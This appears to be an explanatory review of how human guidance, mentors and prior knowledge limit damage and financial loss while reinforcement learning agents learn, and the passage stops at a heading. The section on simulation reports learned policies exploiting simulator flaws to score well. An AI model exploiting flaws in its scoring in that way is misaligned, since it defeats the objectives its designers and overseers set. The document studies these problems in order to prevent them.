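# Human Guidance and Prior Knowledge as Safeguards Against Damage and Financial Loss While Machines Learn

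## How a machine that is still learning causes damage and loss

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A learning agent, which can be a program or a robot that a program controls, tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Most of the method's successes have come in games and simulations, where a failed attempt does almost no harm. An agent that controls a real machine or budget still has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some of them break equipment, spoil goods or waste money.

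People can try to reduce these losses while the agent learns by demonstrating the task, blocking bad actions, taking over the controls, or answering its requests for help. They can also give it prior knowledge, meaning anything it receives before it acts, such as rules, a safe starting point or a spending limit. It is hard to establish how much loss this help prevents and what it costs, partly because experimenters rarely measure the loss in money.

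### A robot arm learns to insert a plug

In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) had 22 real robot arms learn tasks such as inserting a plug into a socket in a rigid fixture. Each arm worked with one object: a mains plug, a USB or HDMI connector, a key, or a socket wrench.

The *state* is what the agent can sense at a given moment. In the plainest version of the experiment it consisted of 21 numbers, giving the position, the speed and the estimated outside torque at each of the arm's seven joints. An *action* is a command, here seven numbers that set a speed or a torque for each joint. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, in this case a neural network. The *reward* is the score that follows each action. Voigt and Haddadin used

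reward at step t = 100 × (d₍t−1₎ − d₍t₎),

where d₍t₎ is the gripper's distance from its goal at step t. With distances in metres, a centimetre of progress earns one point, and coming within 2 mm of the goal earns a bonus of 25. An attempt ended after five seconds, or earlier if the gripper left a small box around its start or goal.

This reward ignores how hard the plug strikes the rim of the socket on the way. When the progress points from an attempt are added up, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total depends only on where the gripper started and where it stopped. A designer could subtract points for hard contact, but the agent would have to hit something before it could learn from the penalty.

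Other groups score similar tasks differently. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator judges whether the plug is fully in the socket, and each attempt lasts at most 190 steps. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes both a score for vertical distance to the target and a yes-or-no signal for success. The yes-or-no signal is closer to the factory's goal, but it gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds by luck.

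That luck has to come from *exploration*, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes as taking actions that do not look ideal on present information but help the agent learn about its surroundings. In practice, the software adds random noise to the policy's actions. Without noise, the arm might keep repeating its first poor attempt and never find the slight tilt that lets the plug slide in. But the noise can also press the plug sideways against its own pins.

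### What the arms broke

The worst damage in Voigt and Haddadin's study occurred when the policy commanded forces directly and the experimenters had scaled those forces up because weaker ones could not push the plugs fully in. The arms damaged or destroyed 26 objects with one standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and 31 with another, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The experimenters ran each algorithm three times on each of the 22 tasks, with 500 attempts per run. That is 33,000 attempts per algorithm, or roughly one damaged object per 1,100 to 1,300 attempts. The arms wrecked an HDMI plug, snapped a connector pin and fractured a gripper mount. The resulting policies still succeeded in only 20% (SAC) and 26% (PPO) of their final attempts. The experimenters did not run the next version of the force-commanding design on all the tasks because it destroyed parts at a rate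 above their safety threshold.

The team lost attempts and time as well as parts. A worn plug tip changes the friction and clearance, so the arm is then learning a slightly different task. When the team found damage, it discarded and repeated every attempt made since the part had last passed inspection. Voigt and Haddadin estimate that the whole deep-learning campaign (693,000 attempts in 68 days, including a third algorithm) required about 200 hours of hardware upkeep and about another 200 hours of logging faults and invalid attempts.

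This learning was not entirely unguided. The arms' own software compensated for gravity, the box around the goal kept them near the socket, and experts had chosen the force scaling. The experiment could not have run with less help, since an arm without gravity compensation cannot hold up its own weight. But prior knowledge does not always prevent damage. The experts' force scaling raised both the success rate and the damage, because it reflected knowledge of how to insert plugs rather than how to keep them intact.

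A design with much more knowledge built in caused no damage beyond ordinary wear in 33,760 usable attempts on the same 22 tasks, close to the 33,000 above. Its program specified the phases of approach, contact and insertion and left 33 settings for the arm to learn, while its controller let the arm give way like a spring on contact. The design differs from the others in many ways, so the experiment cannot show which piece of knowledge prevented the damage. Voigt and Haddadin favour the springy controller as the explanation, and they are probably right.

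*Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) describes an older and more famous case. A small drone took off indoors, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and chose another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 environments over 40 hours of flight, or about once every 12 or 13 seconds. Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible, because the protective hulls were cheap and easy to replace. They used images from just before each impact and from earlier in the flight to train a classifier that judges whether it is safe to go straight ahead, and did not use reinforcement learning.

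The crashes were deliberate. They provided examples of what to avoid, which recordings of human flights lack because human pilots do not fly into avoidable obstacles. With the crash data, the drone flew further before a collision than human pilots did in two of six test environments (115 m against 96 m in one hallway) and less far in the other four. Mistakes that cause little damage or loss can be useful, and a safeguard that prevents them also prevents the agent from learning to recognize them.

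### Wear, waste and lost data

Wear is slower and harder to see than a collision, and part of it comes from the random noise that learning algorithms use to explore. Many algorithms draw fresh noise at every step, so successive commands have little to do with each other and the joints shudder. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, measured this in simulation as the average squared size of a₍t₎ − 2a₍t−1₎ + a₍t−2₎, where a₍t₎ is the command at step t. This quantity is zero when the commands change at a steady rate and grows when they jump about. For a simulated arm driven by noise alone, it was 2.35 with step-by-step noise and 0.12 with noise that drifts slowly. However, the gripper's furthest distance from its start averaged 61 cm with the drifting noise, compared with 25 cm with step-by-step noise, and López and Cruz warn that drifting noise can drive a robot into the edges of its workspace.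 Drifting noise may therefore reduce wear but make collisions more likely. These figures come from commands to a simulated robot, and the study did not measure wear on physical parts.

*The Open Ant* (2026) reports that a walking robot gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned. By contrast, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a joystick-moving robot for under $1,000, put all its moving parts on bearings, and ran weeks of non-stop reinforcement learning on it without a mechanical failure. Choosing hardware that can survive bad actions also uses prior knowledge, in a sense, and it does not require anyone to specify in advance which actions are bad.

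In a factory, a machine that is still learning can spoil material. In one of the assembly jobs that Voigt and Haddadin took from industry, sideways forces of a few newtons permanently bend the connector pins, and pushing too hard cracks the plastic housing.

Software agents can also lose money and data while they learn. An agent learning to bid for advertising space could spend a week's budget on worthless bids before the sales figures come in, and one learning to tidy a file server could delete a folder that nobody had backed up. These examples are hypothetical, but as with the plug, the agent causes the loss by acting in order to find out what happens.

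### Mistakes, catastrophes and what can be undone

Most bad actions are only suboptimal. When the arm misses the socket by three millimetres, it earns a poor score and loses a few seconds. A *catastrophic action* is one that somebody judges unacceptable even on the first attempt. That judgment depends on the setting as well as the action. Gandhi's drone could acceptably hit walls over and over, but the same flight into a person's face would be unacceptable.

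Whether damage can be reversed depends on who is there to reverse it. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm move a cube back and forth between a table and a tray. When the arm knocked the cube out of its own reach, it could not continue, but a person could quickly put the cube back. Neither the arm nor that person could fix a bent pin, although someone with a spare connector could replace the damaged one, at a price. In software, backups serve the same purpose as the spare. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compare agents on how well they backtrack from harm that has already happened. The usual logic of trial and error fails when nothing can undo the result, and there are proofs that no agent can be sure of avoiding such mistakes by that method alone.

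Harm during learning is also different from harm after deployment. A policy that never breaks a plug in service may have broken thirty during training, and a test of the finished policy will not show it. Tests can also miss later failures. Telrandhe and Sharma's policy for placing the cube succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on its own, but in 28 of 47 attempts when it ran in a continuous loop, and it was not learning in either case. Javed and colleagues found that even small differences between learning and deployment conditions can make a policy much worse, and they conclude that robots need to keep adapting on the job. If they are right, the two kinds of harm will become harder to separate, because deployed machines will still be exploring.

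### Four ways to count the loss

Researchers most often count *training violations*, which are collisions, broken limits or other failures that happen while the agent is learning. The meaning of a count depends on the event being counted. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) reports 162 "catastrophes" for an unassisted learner, each of which is a marker entering a fire square on a four-by-four grid. *SafeExplorer* (2026) counts the falls of a four-legged robot and states that the falls are simulated. Ranking 162 fire squares, 31 damaged objects and 11,500 drone crashes by number therefore doesn't show which caused the most loss.

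The *intervention rate* is the share of training steps in which a human is in control. A falling rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. A run with no violations can still be very expensive if a person controlled the agent for half of it.

*Repair cost* covers broken parts and the labour of replacing them, but not idle machines, discarded data or anything wasted without breaking. *Money lost* is broader, and is the only one of the four measures that would include the advertising agent's week of losses. It provides little information about near misses, which may be the best warning of a rare and very large loss.

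To turn one measure into another you need prices. Telrandhe and Sharma make this explicit. They log the seconds, the joint travel (as a stand-in for wear) and the calls for human help that each attempt uses up, and propose to value an attempt as

gain − (λ₁ × seconds + λ₂ × joint travel + λ₃ × calls for help),

where the three weights λ express what an operator thinks a second, a unit of movement and an interruption are worth. In their pilot session failed attempts used 242 of the 434 seconds in which the policies were running. Whether that is a serious loss depends entirely on the weights, and they give no figures in money. Neither do Voigt and Haddadin, for any of the objects their arms destroyed.

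### Why simulation removes only part of the problem

Training the agent in a simulator and then moving the finished policy to the real machine prevents many real collisions, but simulators are least accurate about the events that break things. Voigt and Haddadin point out that even the best contact simulators treat objects as rigid, and so miss the bending and variable friction that determine whether a plug goes in. They report that IndustReal, the closest earlier system, used thousands of GPU hours and reached 83% success on simple 3D-printed pegs, but failed on electronic connectors.

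An agent learning in simulation also tends to exploit the simulator's errors, because it searches for whatever scores well and a flaw in the simulated physics can score very well. *The Open Ant* reports policies of this kind from its early attempts to transfer from simulation. *Robotic World Model* (2025) describes the same problem in a simulator that is itself a neural network. The policy exploited small errors in the network, became overconfident and collided more than 20 times on average during online learning. Those collisions took place in a second simulation that stood in for reality, where they served as useful corrections. On a real robot they would have been a hazard, which is one reason the paper gives for not training on one.

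The machine must therefore still do some of its learning in the real world, or its owner must accept a policy that does not quite fit real conditions. A simulator is also a form of prior knowledge, because people who understood the physics had to build it. Like other forms of prior knowledge, it protects only against the dangers its makers thought to include.

### The claim as an argument

The case for human guidance and prior knowledge as a protection against loss rests on four premises:

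1. An agent that learns without guidance will make harmful mistakes.
2. Its supervisors or designers know some of those mistakes in advance.
3. That knowledge can reach the agent before it acts.
4. Supplying the knowledge costs less than the losses it prevents.

Almost by definition, a learner that explores without guidance will make mistakes. Those mistakes need not be harmful, as the joystick robot shows, so a claim of harm needs a separate argument for each machine.

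People know some dangers beforehand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a tiny bit of prior knowledge about tigers is enough to tell which of two options is safer, but that an agent running a power grid could fail in so many ways that it may become very hard to anticipate every catastrophic one. Guidance based on this partial knowledge can reduce losses but doesn't guarantee a limit on them.

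Human guidance and built-in prior knowledge differ in how quickly they can act. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argues that after seeing only a little data a person can demonstrate a task or stop a catastrophic action, while an unaided algorithm may need thousands or millions of samples. But Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, note that when a system acts faster than human reaction time, it becomes hard to tell which action a person's feedback was about. A supervisor trying to block an action in time seems likely to have even more difficulty. A successful plug insertion takes about a second, but the controller inside the arm updates a thousand times a second, so a force limit written into it can act in time.

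The case for human supervision is weakest on cost. Waytowich and colleagues call the human a valuable but finite source of information, and Prakash and colleagues warn that supervising a complicated task can take an infeasible amount of labour. The break-even point depends on wages, repair prices and how often the supervisor is wrong. A supervisor who prevented every crash would have saved Gandhi and colleagues some cheap hulls but ruined their experiment, which relied on crashes. On an assembly line where a few newtons of force ruin the part, supervision could easily save more than it costs.

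## Why trial and error alone cannot avoid irreversible mistakes

Gandhi's drone could learn from hitting walls because it could take off again afterwards. An agent that learns only from the results of its own actions has to make a permanent mistake before it can learn to avoid it, and by then the lesson is useless. Several researchers have formalized this observation in theorems, most of which concern *regret*, or how much less reward the agent collects than some reference, such as an ideal policy or a human supervisor. The theorems are stated in terms of rewards, probabilities of disaster and requests for help, and none of them measures money.

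### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe distinguishes them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns one point on every step, while a single use of action b sends the agent to a *trap*, a state that gives no reward whatever the agent does afterwards. In the second, the two actions swap roles. An agent that starts with action a with probability p falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. In that world,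 the agent's expected loss over T steps is about T/2 or more. A better learning algorithm can't help, because the agent has no data to learn from when it makes its first choice.

Real machines almost always have some hint about which action is dangerous, but that hint has to come from outside the agent's own trials, which is the point of the example.

One might also hope that an agent could explore so sparingly that it never does the fatal thing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this fails for a large class of agents. They considered agents with a guarantee of eventually acting as well as possible, from wherever they have ended up, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. However often it has tried some course of action, there is a possible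 world, consistent with all its experience, in which one more try brings maximal reward forever, and an agent with a guarantee for every world can't ignore that one. If destroying itself remains possible, one of its tries will eventually do it. The agent escapes only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. (The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever.)

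As a child, one of Cohen's team of three wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. A machine can likewise stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the machine then has no guarantee of finding the best policy.

### How small risks add up

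An agent can also ruin itself through actions that each look safe. If every step carries an independent 0.01% chance of ruin, the agent survives T steps with probability 0.9999 to the power T. That is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and about 37% for 10,000. A machine that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it would need to keep the risk per step to about one in a million.

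A falling risk may not be enough either. If an agent's chance of ruin is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, its average risk per step goes to zero, but so does its chance of surviving T steps, which is exactly 1/(T + 1).

Learning theorists usually ask for *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. That is a sensible target when each mistake reduces reward only slightly. When mistakes can be catastrophic, the total risk over the whole run has to be small, which is much harder to achieve.

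### Three ways out

Most researchers in the field assume that the agent can recover from every error. The experimenter may reset the agent at intervals, or the environment may let it reach any state from any other. A less obvious version of this assumption is to judge the agent only by what it could still achieve from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in a permanently bad state ("Hell") then counts as a success, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

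Theorists often make simplifying assumptions, and an algorithm built on them may still work when they are slightly wrong. For example, an algorithm designed for well-behaved noise often does only a little worse on real noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming every mistake can be reversed is an exception. An algorithm that relies on this assumption may fail catastrophically because its design does not account for catastrophe.

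Another way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to give the agent prior knowledge. The designer may tell it exactly which actions are forbidden, or give it a starting policy known to be safe, from which it can explore. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied how much a weaker form of prior knowledge can help. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and on each step it either follows that policy or abstains, which is always safe and earns nothing. Following the policy can earn at most one point but can lose any amount, although the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

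Research on learning agents has found that caution is necessary but has limits. If situations are spread out widely enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, and the best it can do is abstain forever. Between these extremes, an agent that explores only close to what it knows achieves sublinear regret. These results all assume that the agent can safely do nothing. A robot arm can usually hold still above a socket, but a drone will fall if its motors stop in mid-air.

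The remaining option is to let the agent ask for help, which Kosoy treats as another way of supplying prior knowledge. People who can do a task already know how to avoid its traps, but that knowledge is hard to transfer to an algorithm. Someone can write it down as a formal specification or stay available while the agent learns. Kosoy finds the second approach especially attractive because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalize.

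### A mentor, and a rule about similar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) worked out when asking for help is enough to avoid irreversible mistakes. At each step, their agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or asks a *mentor*, a supervisor with a fixed policy m. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action m(x), and that action takes effect.

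Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's objective is the product of its payoffs,

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ₍T₎,

because this is its chance of getting through all T steps. In a sum of 10,000 payoffs, a single zero would make hardly any difference. In the product, it makes the whole result zero. The agent's regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of its own, and the aim is for this total to go to zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees whether an accident happened and not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

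A machine rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so an answer is useful only if it also applies to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their assumption about this *local generalization*. It requires that there be some number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Both terms on the left describe the same situation, x. The first is the payoff from doing what the mentor would do there, and the second is the payoff from copying what the mentor did in x′. If the two situations are close together, copying adds little risk. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L were 0.1 per millimetre, copying the advice would add at most one percentage point of risk. Without some assumption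 of this kind, the agent cannot avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Even with a mentor and local generalization, the general problem is impossible to solve. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are problems on which the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as the number of steps grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the worst case, then, the agent has to keep asking for help on a fixed share of its steps forever, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

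The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small average risk of L/(4f). Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other. An agent that asks the mentor too rarely gets no answer in most sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time.

A rough estimate from the proof puts the agent's chance of survival at exp(−LT/(8f)), where f is the square root of T times the number of requests. Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes T^(2/3) requests. In a million steps it makes 10,000 requests, and the worst case has 100,000 sections. Each wrong action has an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but the agent takes so many that its chance of survival is about 29%. In a trillion steps it makes 100 million requests, and its chance of survival is about four in a million.

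This is a worst case in a strong sense. The right action may switch back and forth tens of thousands of times while a single number goes from 0 to 1, and few human supervisors behave like that. The positive result of Plaut, Zhu and Russell rules such cases out with two conditions:

- The mentor's policy must belong to a set of candidate policies that the agent knows, and that set must have a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy to match every possible pattern of answers. The set of rules of the form "stop when the force exceeds some threshold" has a VC dimension of one.
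- The inputs must be *smooth*, meaning that no small region of possible inputs receives more than a fixed multiple of its fair share. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the candidate policies have to pass a stricter test (a finite Littlestone dimension), which the threshold rules fail.

A fairly natural algorithm works under these conditions. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. On each step it picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor has already recommended that policy's action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, though designers of working systems often use cruder rules for when to ask. The agent also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights up to date. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity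 check limits the harm from each mistake. As T grows, both the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

### Earning reward without resets

A robot arm that never moves may avoid catastrophe, but it is useless. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to collect reward. Nobody resets their agent, and some states may be impossible to reach from others. They compare two runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent, so each faces the consequences of its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, nearly the maximum.

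The algorithm again follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. The new part is a proof that avoiding catastrophe, in the demanding sense above, also secures reward. If an algorithm keeps its total catastrophe regret below R on every problem of this kind, its reward regret is at most (T + 1) × R. Roughly speaking, R limits how far the agent's situations can drift away from those the mentor would have reached, and such a drift can cost at most T points. The algorithm makes R shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithm. Multiplying by T gives

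T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This expression limits both the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and the expected number of times it asks for help. It does not count catastrophes. Both totals grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and it becomes self-sufficient.

How much more slowly depends on n, the number of quantities that describe the situation. The figures below ignore all constants.

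| n | Limit over a million steps | Steps until the limit falls to 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10²² |
| 21 | 730,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The last row corresponds to Voigt and Haddadin's plug-inserting arms, whose state had 21 numbers. With a state of ten numbers, a machine making a thousand decisions a second would need about 300 billion years to reach 10%. If each answer took the mentor ten seconds, 32,000 requests would take about 90 hours and 530,000 would take nearly 1,500.

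The guarantee on reward is even weaker because the full regret limit also contains the factor L and a term that grows with log T. If L, the VC dimension and the smoothness constant are all 1, the limit for ten numbers and a million steps is nearly 8 million points. The agent can't lose more than a million points in a million steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

These are upper limits, and an agent might need far less help in practice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The bounds are this weak because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the cause, since an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko, which assumes that every error is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent. Recorded data could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to learn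 everything about the space by asking. For now the theorem is best read as a proof that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, though it gives little idea of how much help a particular robot would need.

### Agents with a list of possible worlds

Kosoy earlier obtained a guarantee without any notion of similarity. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. It takes the planned action only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it lets the mentor choose. The guarantee requires that the mentor never enter a trap and always have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

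Under these conditions, the agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mentor who acts almost at random, as long as the mentor acts safely. The guarantee of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues only ensures that the agent matches the mentor. The number of requests is also much smaller. For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, the leading terms give a regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 requests. However, both limits also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a list of 1,000 multiplies them by more than 30,000. The truth must also be on the list, and the world must have a finite number of states, so the designer must already know a great deal to meet these requirements.

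*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider infinitely many models of the world. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

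Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause it is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world and c is a constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a doctored copy of the true model, which is identical except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can count against the copy. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the copy seriously and avoids the event. Nobody has to describe the danger in advance, or even be able to recognize it.

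This guarantee is impressive but demanding. If c × w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. The agent also avoids harmless new events, because the theorem applies to good and bad events alike, and only the mentor can be relied on to try the harmless ones. Cohen and Hutter note that the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models, and their performance results don't cover how long anything takes.

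Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design and added rates to its performance guarantee. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor when its expected future reward falls too low, and also at random times to explore. It does about as well as the best of several mentors, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

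The share of time the mentor is in control approaches zero, but slowly. At step one million, the agent still has a 1% chance per step of starting a period of mentor control. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step of delay, the schedule makes each period about 230 steps long, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time.

### What a real machine would need

No guarantee that an agent will match its mentor protects against the mentor's own mistakes. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing ruin on each step, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should build the application. This seems a reasonable demand for inserting plugs, which people do every day without bending the pins.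 It is much harder to meet in tasks where even experts have serious accidents.

The mentor's job is in one respect easier than that of a supervisor who must block bad actions, because the mentor needs to know a safe action but doesn't need to recognize every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might never stumble into some complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet fail to see the danger when a machine begins it.

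The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, so the agent has to ask while it can still wait. Most of these proofs assume that the mentor's policy stays the same, but people get tired and change their minds. Liaw and Plaut add that giving each machine a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of machines grows.

Local generalization is doubtful in the situations where damage can occur. A few newtons of sideways force separate a good insertion from a bent pin, so a small difference between two situations can make a large difference in risk. L is then large, and the upper limit on regret grows in proportion to it. A better description of the situation could help by putting safe and dangerous cases further apart, even if the agent did not know that description explicitly. But the agent would need to measure perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim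 and colleagues compare to a major open problem in machine learning. It would also need to observe everything relevant. The arm's 21 joint readings do not show a worn plug tip, so two situations that look identical to the agent could carry different risks.

Some machines come much closer to meeting the assumptions. One example would be an industrial oven that adjusts its heating every ten minutes based on one temperature, with an experienced operator nearby. It would make about 52,600 decisions a year. Again ignoring constants, the limit on requests would be about 3,500, or nine or ten a day, which the operator would have plenty of time to answer.

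## Starting from human demonstrations

An operator can give an oven's controller advice ten times a day, but nobody can keep up with a drone that might need it ten times a second. Developers of fast machines therefore often collect this guidance in advance by recording a person doing the task. *Imitation learning* turns these recordings, called *demonstrations*, into a policy, so the agent starts with a rough copy of human behaviour instead of random actions.

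### From a recording to a first policy

Many recordings of robots come from *teleoperation*. As Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), a person moves the robot with controls connected directly to it, while a computer records the robot's state, the camera images and the person's actions. Each recorded moment gives one training example, consisting of a state s₍t₎ and the action a₍t₎ that the person chose there. The usual measure of how badly a policy π copies the person is the squared error,

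loss = Σ₍t₎ ‖π(s₍t₎) − a₍t₎‖².

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, used this loss to teach a simulated quadrotor to land on a small platform. The state was 15 numbers, including the drone's position and speed and the place of the landing pad in the camera image. The action was four joystick commands. Training went as follows:

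1. A person flies the drone, and the computer stores the states and commands.
2. The program draws 64 stored moments at random.
3. The policy, a neural network, computes its own commands for those moments, and the program averages the squared differences. If the person pushed a stick to 0.5 and the network outputs 0.3, that command contributes 0.04.
4. The program shifts the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the average.
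5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the average falls to 0.005 or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The drone doesn't have to move during steps 2 to 5, so the policy can make its first and worst mistakes without hitting anything. This is the main way demonstrations protect a machine. Recording the demonstrations still carries some risk. Potter mentions accidents in which operators forget they are connected to the robot and move in a way it can't handle.

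Goecks and colleagues also trained the same drone from scratch with PPO, one of the two algorithms that broke plugs in Voigt and Haddadin's study. After 1,000 attempts it still could not land, whereas policies trained on 20 demonstrations landed 76% of the time. But when the experimenters fixed the throttle so that the drone sank at a steady speed, PPO had only two commands to learn, and it landed 100% of the time after about 500 attempts. This built-in rule for descending made the task learnable, although 500 practice landings would still be a lot for a real drone.

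### Compounding error

A controller trained to copy a person never does so perfectly, and its mistakes can lead it into situations the person never faced. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into this problem when they taught a small drone to fly through a forest. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of the recordings show straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller steered slightly worse and sometimes ended up heading straight for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been. The recordings contained no examples of the hard turn it then needed. One small error thus makes the next more likely, which researchers call *compounding error*.

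Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert meets, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

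With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10 units. If each error cost one unit and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units.

The worst case can happen. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on the first step in 10% of runs, but never makes one later as long as it stays on the expert's path. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. If a first-step mistake is unrecoverable and the policy then incurs a penalty of one unit on every step, the expected total penalty is 10% of 100, or 10 units. If the same errors were spread evenly over the run and were just as permanent, the expected total would be about 4.9. These units are not money, and because the penalty is capped at one unit per step, a wrecked machine counts only for the steps left in the run.

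More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a person's laps, and it kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were all very similar. Careful data collection can even widen the gap. In *Imagining Recovery (2026)*, the experimenters recorded 100 demonstrations for each of three robot skills and discarded those that failed a quality check, so the robot's task-specific training included no collisions or displaced objects. Gandhi's deliberate crashes filled a gap of this kind.

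A low loss on the recordings is also weak evidence that a policy is safe to run. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone on about 5.5 million frames of flight through forests by an expert planning program. The policy's typical error on held-out recordings was 0.02 m/s, yet it failed all 60 of its test missions. It had learned to repeat its own last command. When Lee swapped in the camera image or the goal from a different moment, the output changed by only 0.01 m/s, but swapping the last command changed it by 0.85 m/s. An expert's command is nearly the same from one moment to the next, so repetition scores very well on recordings, but in flight it leaves the drone's drift uncorrected.

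### DAgger, and who is flying

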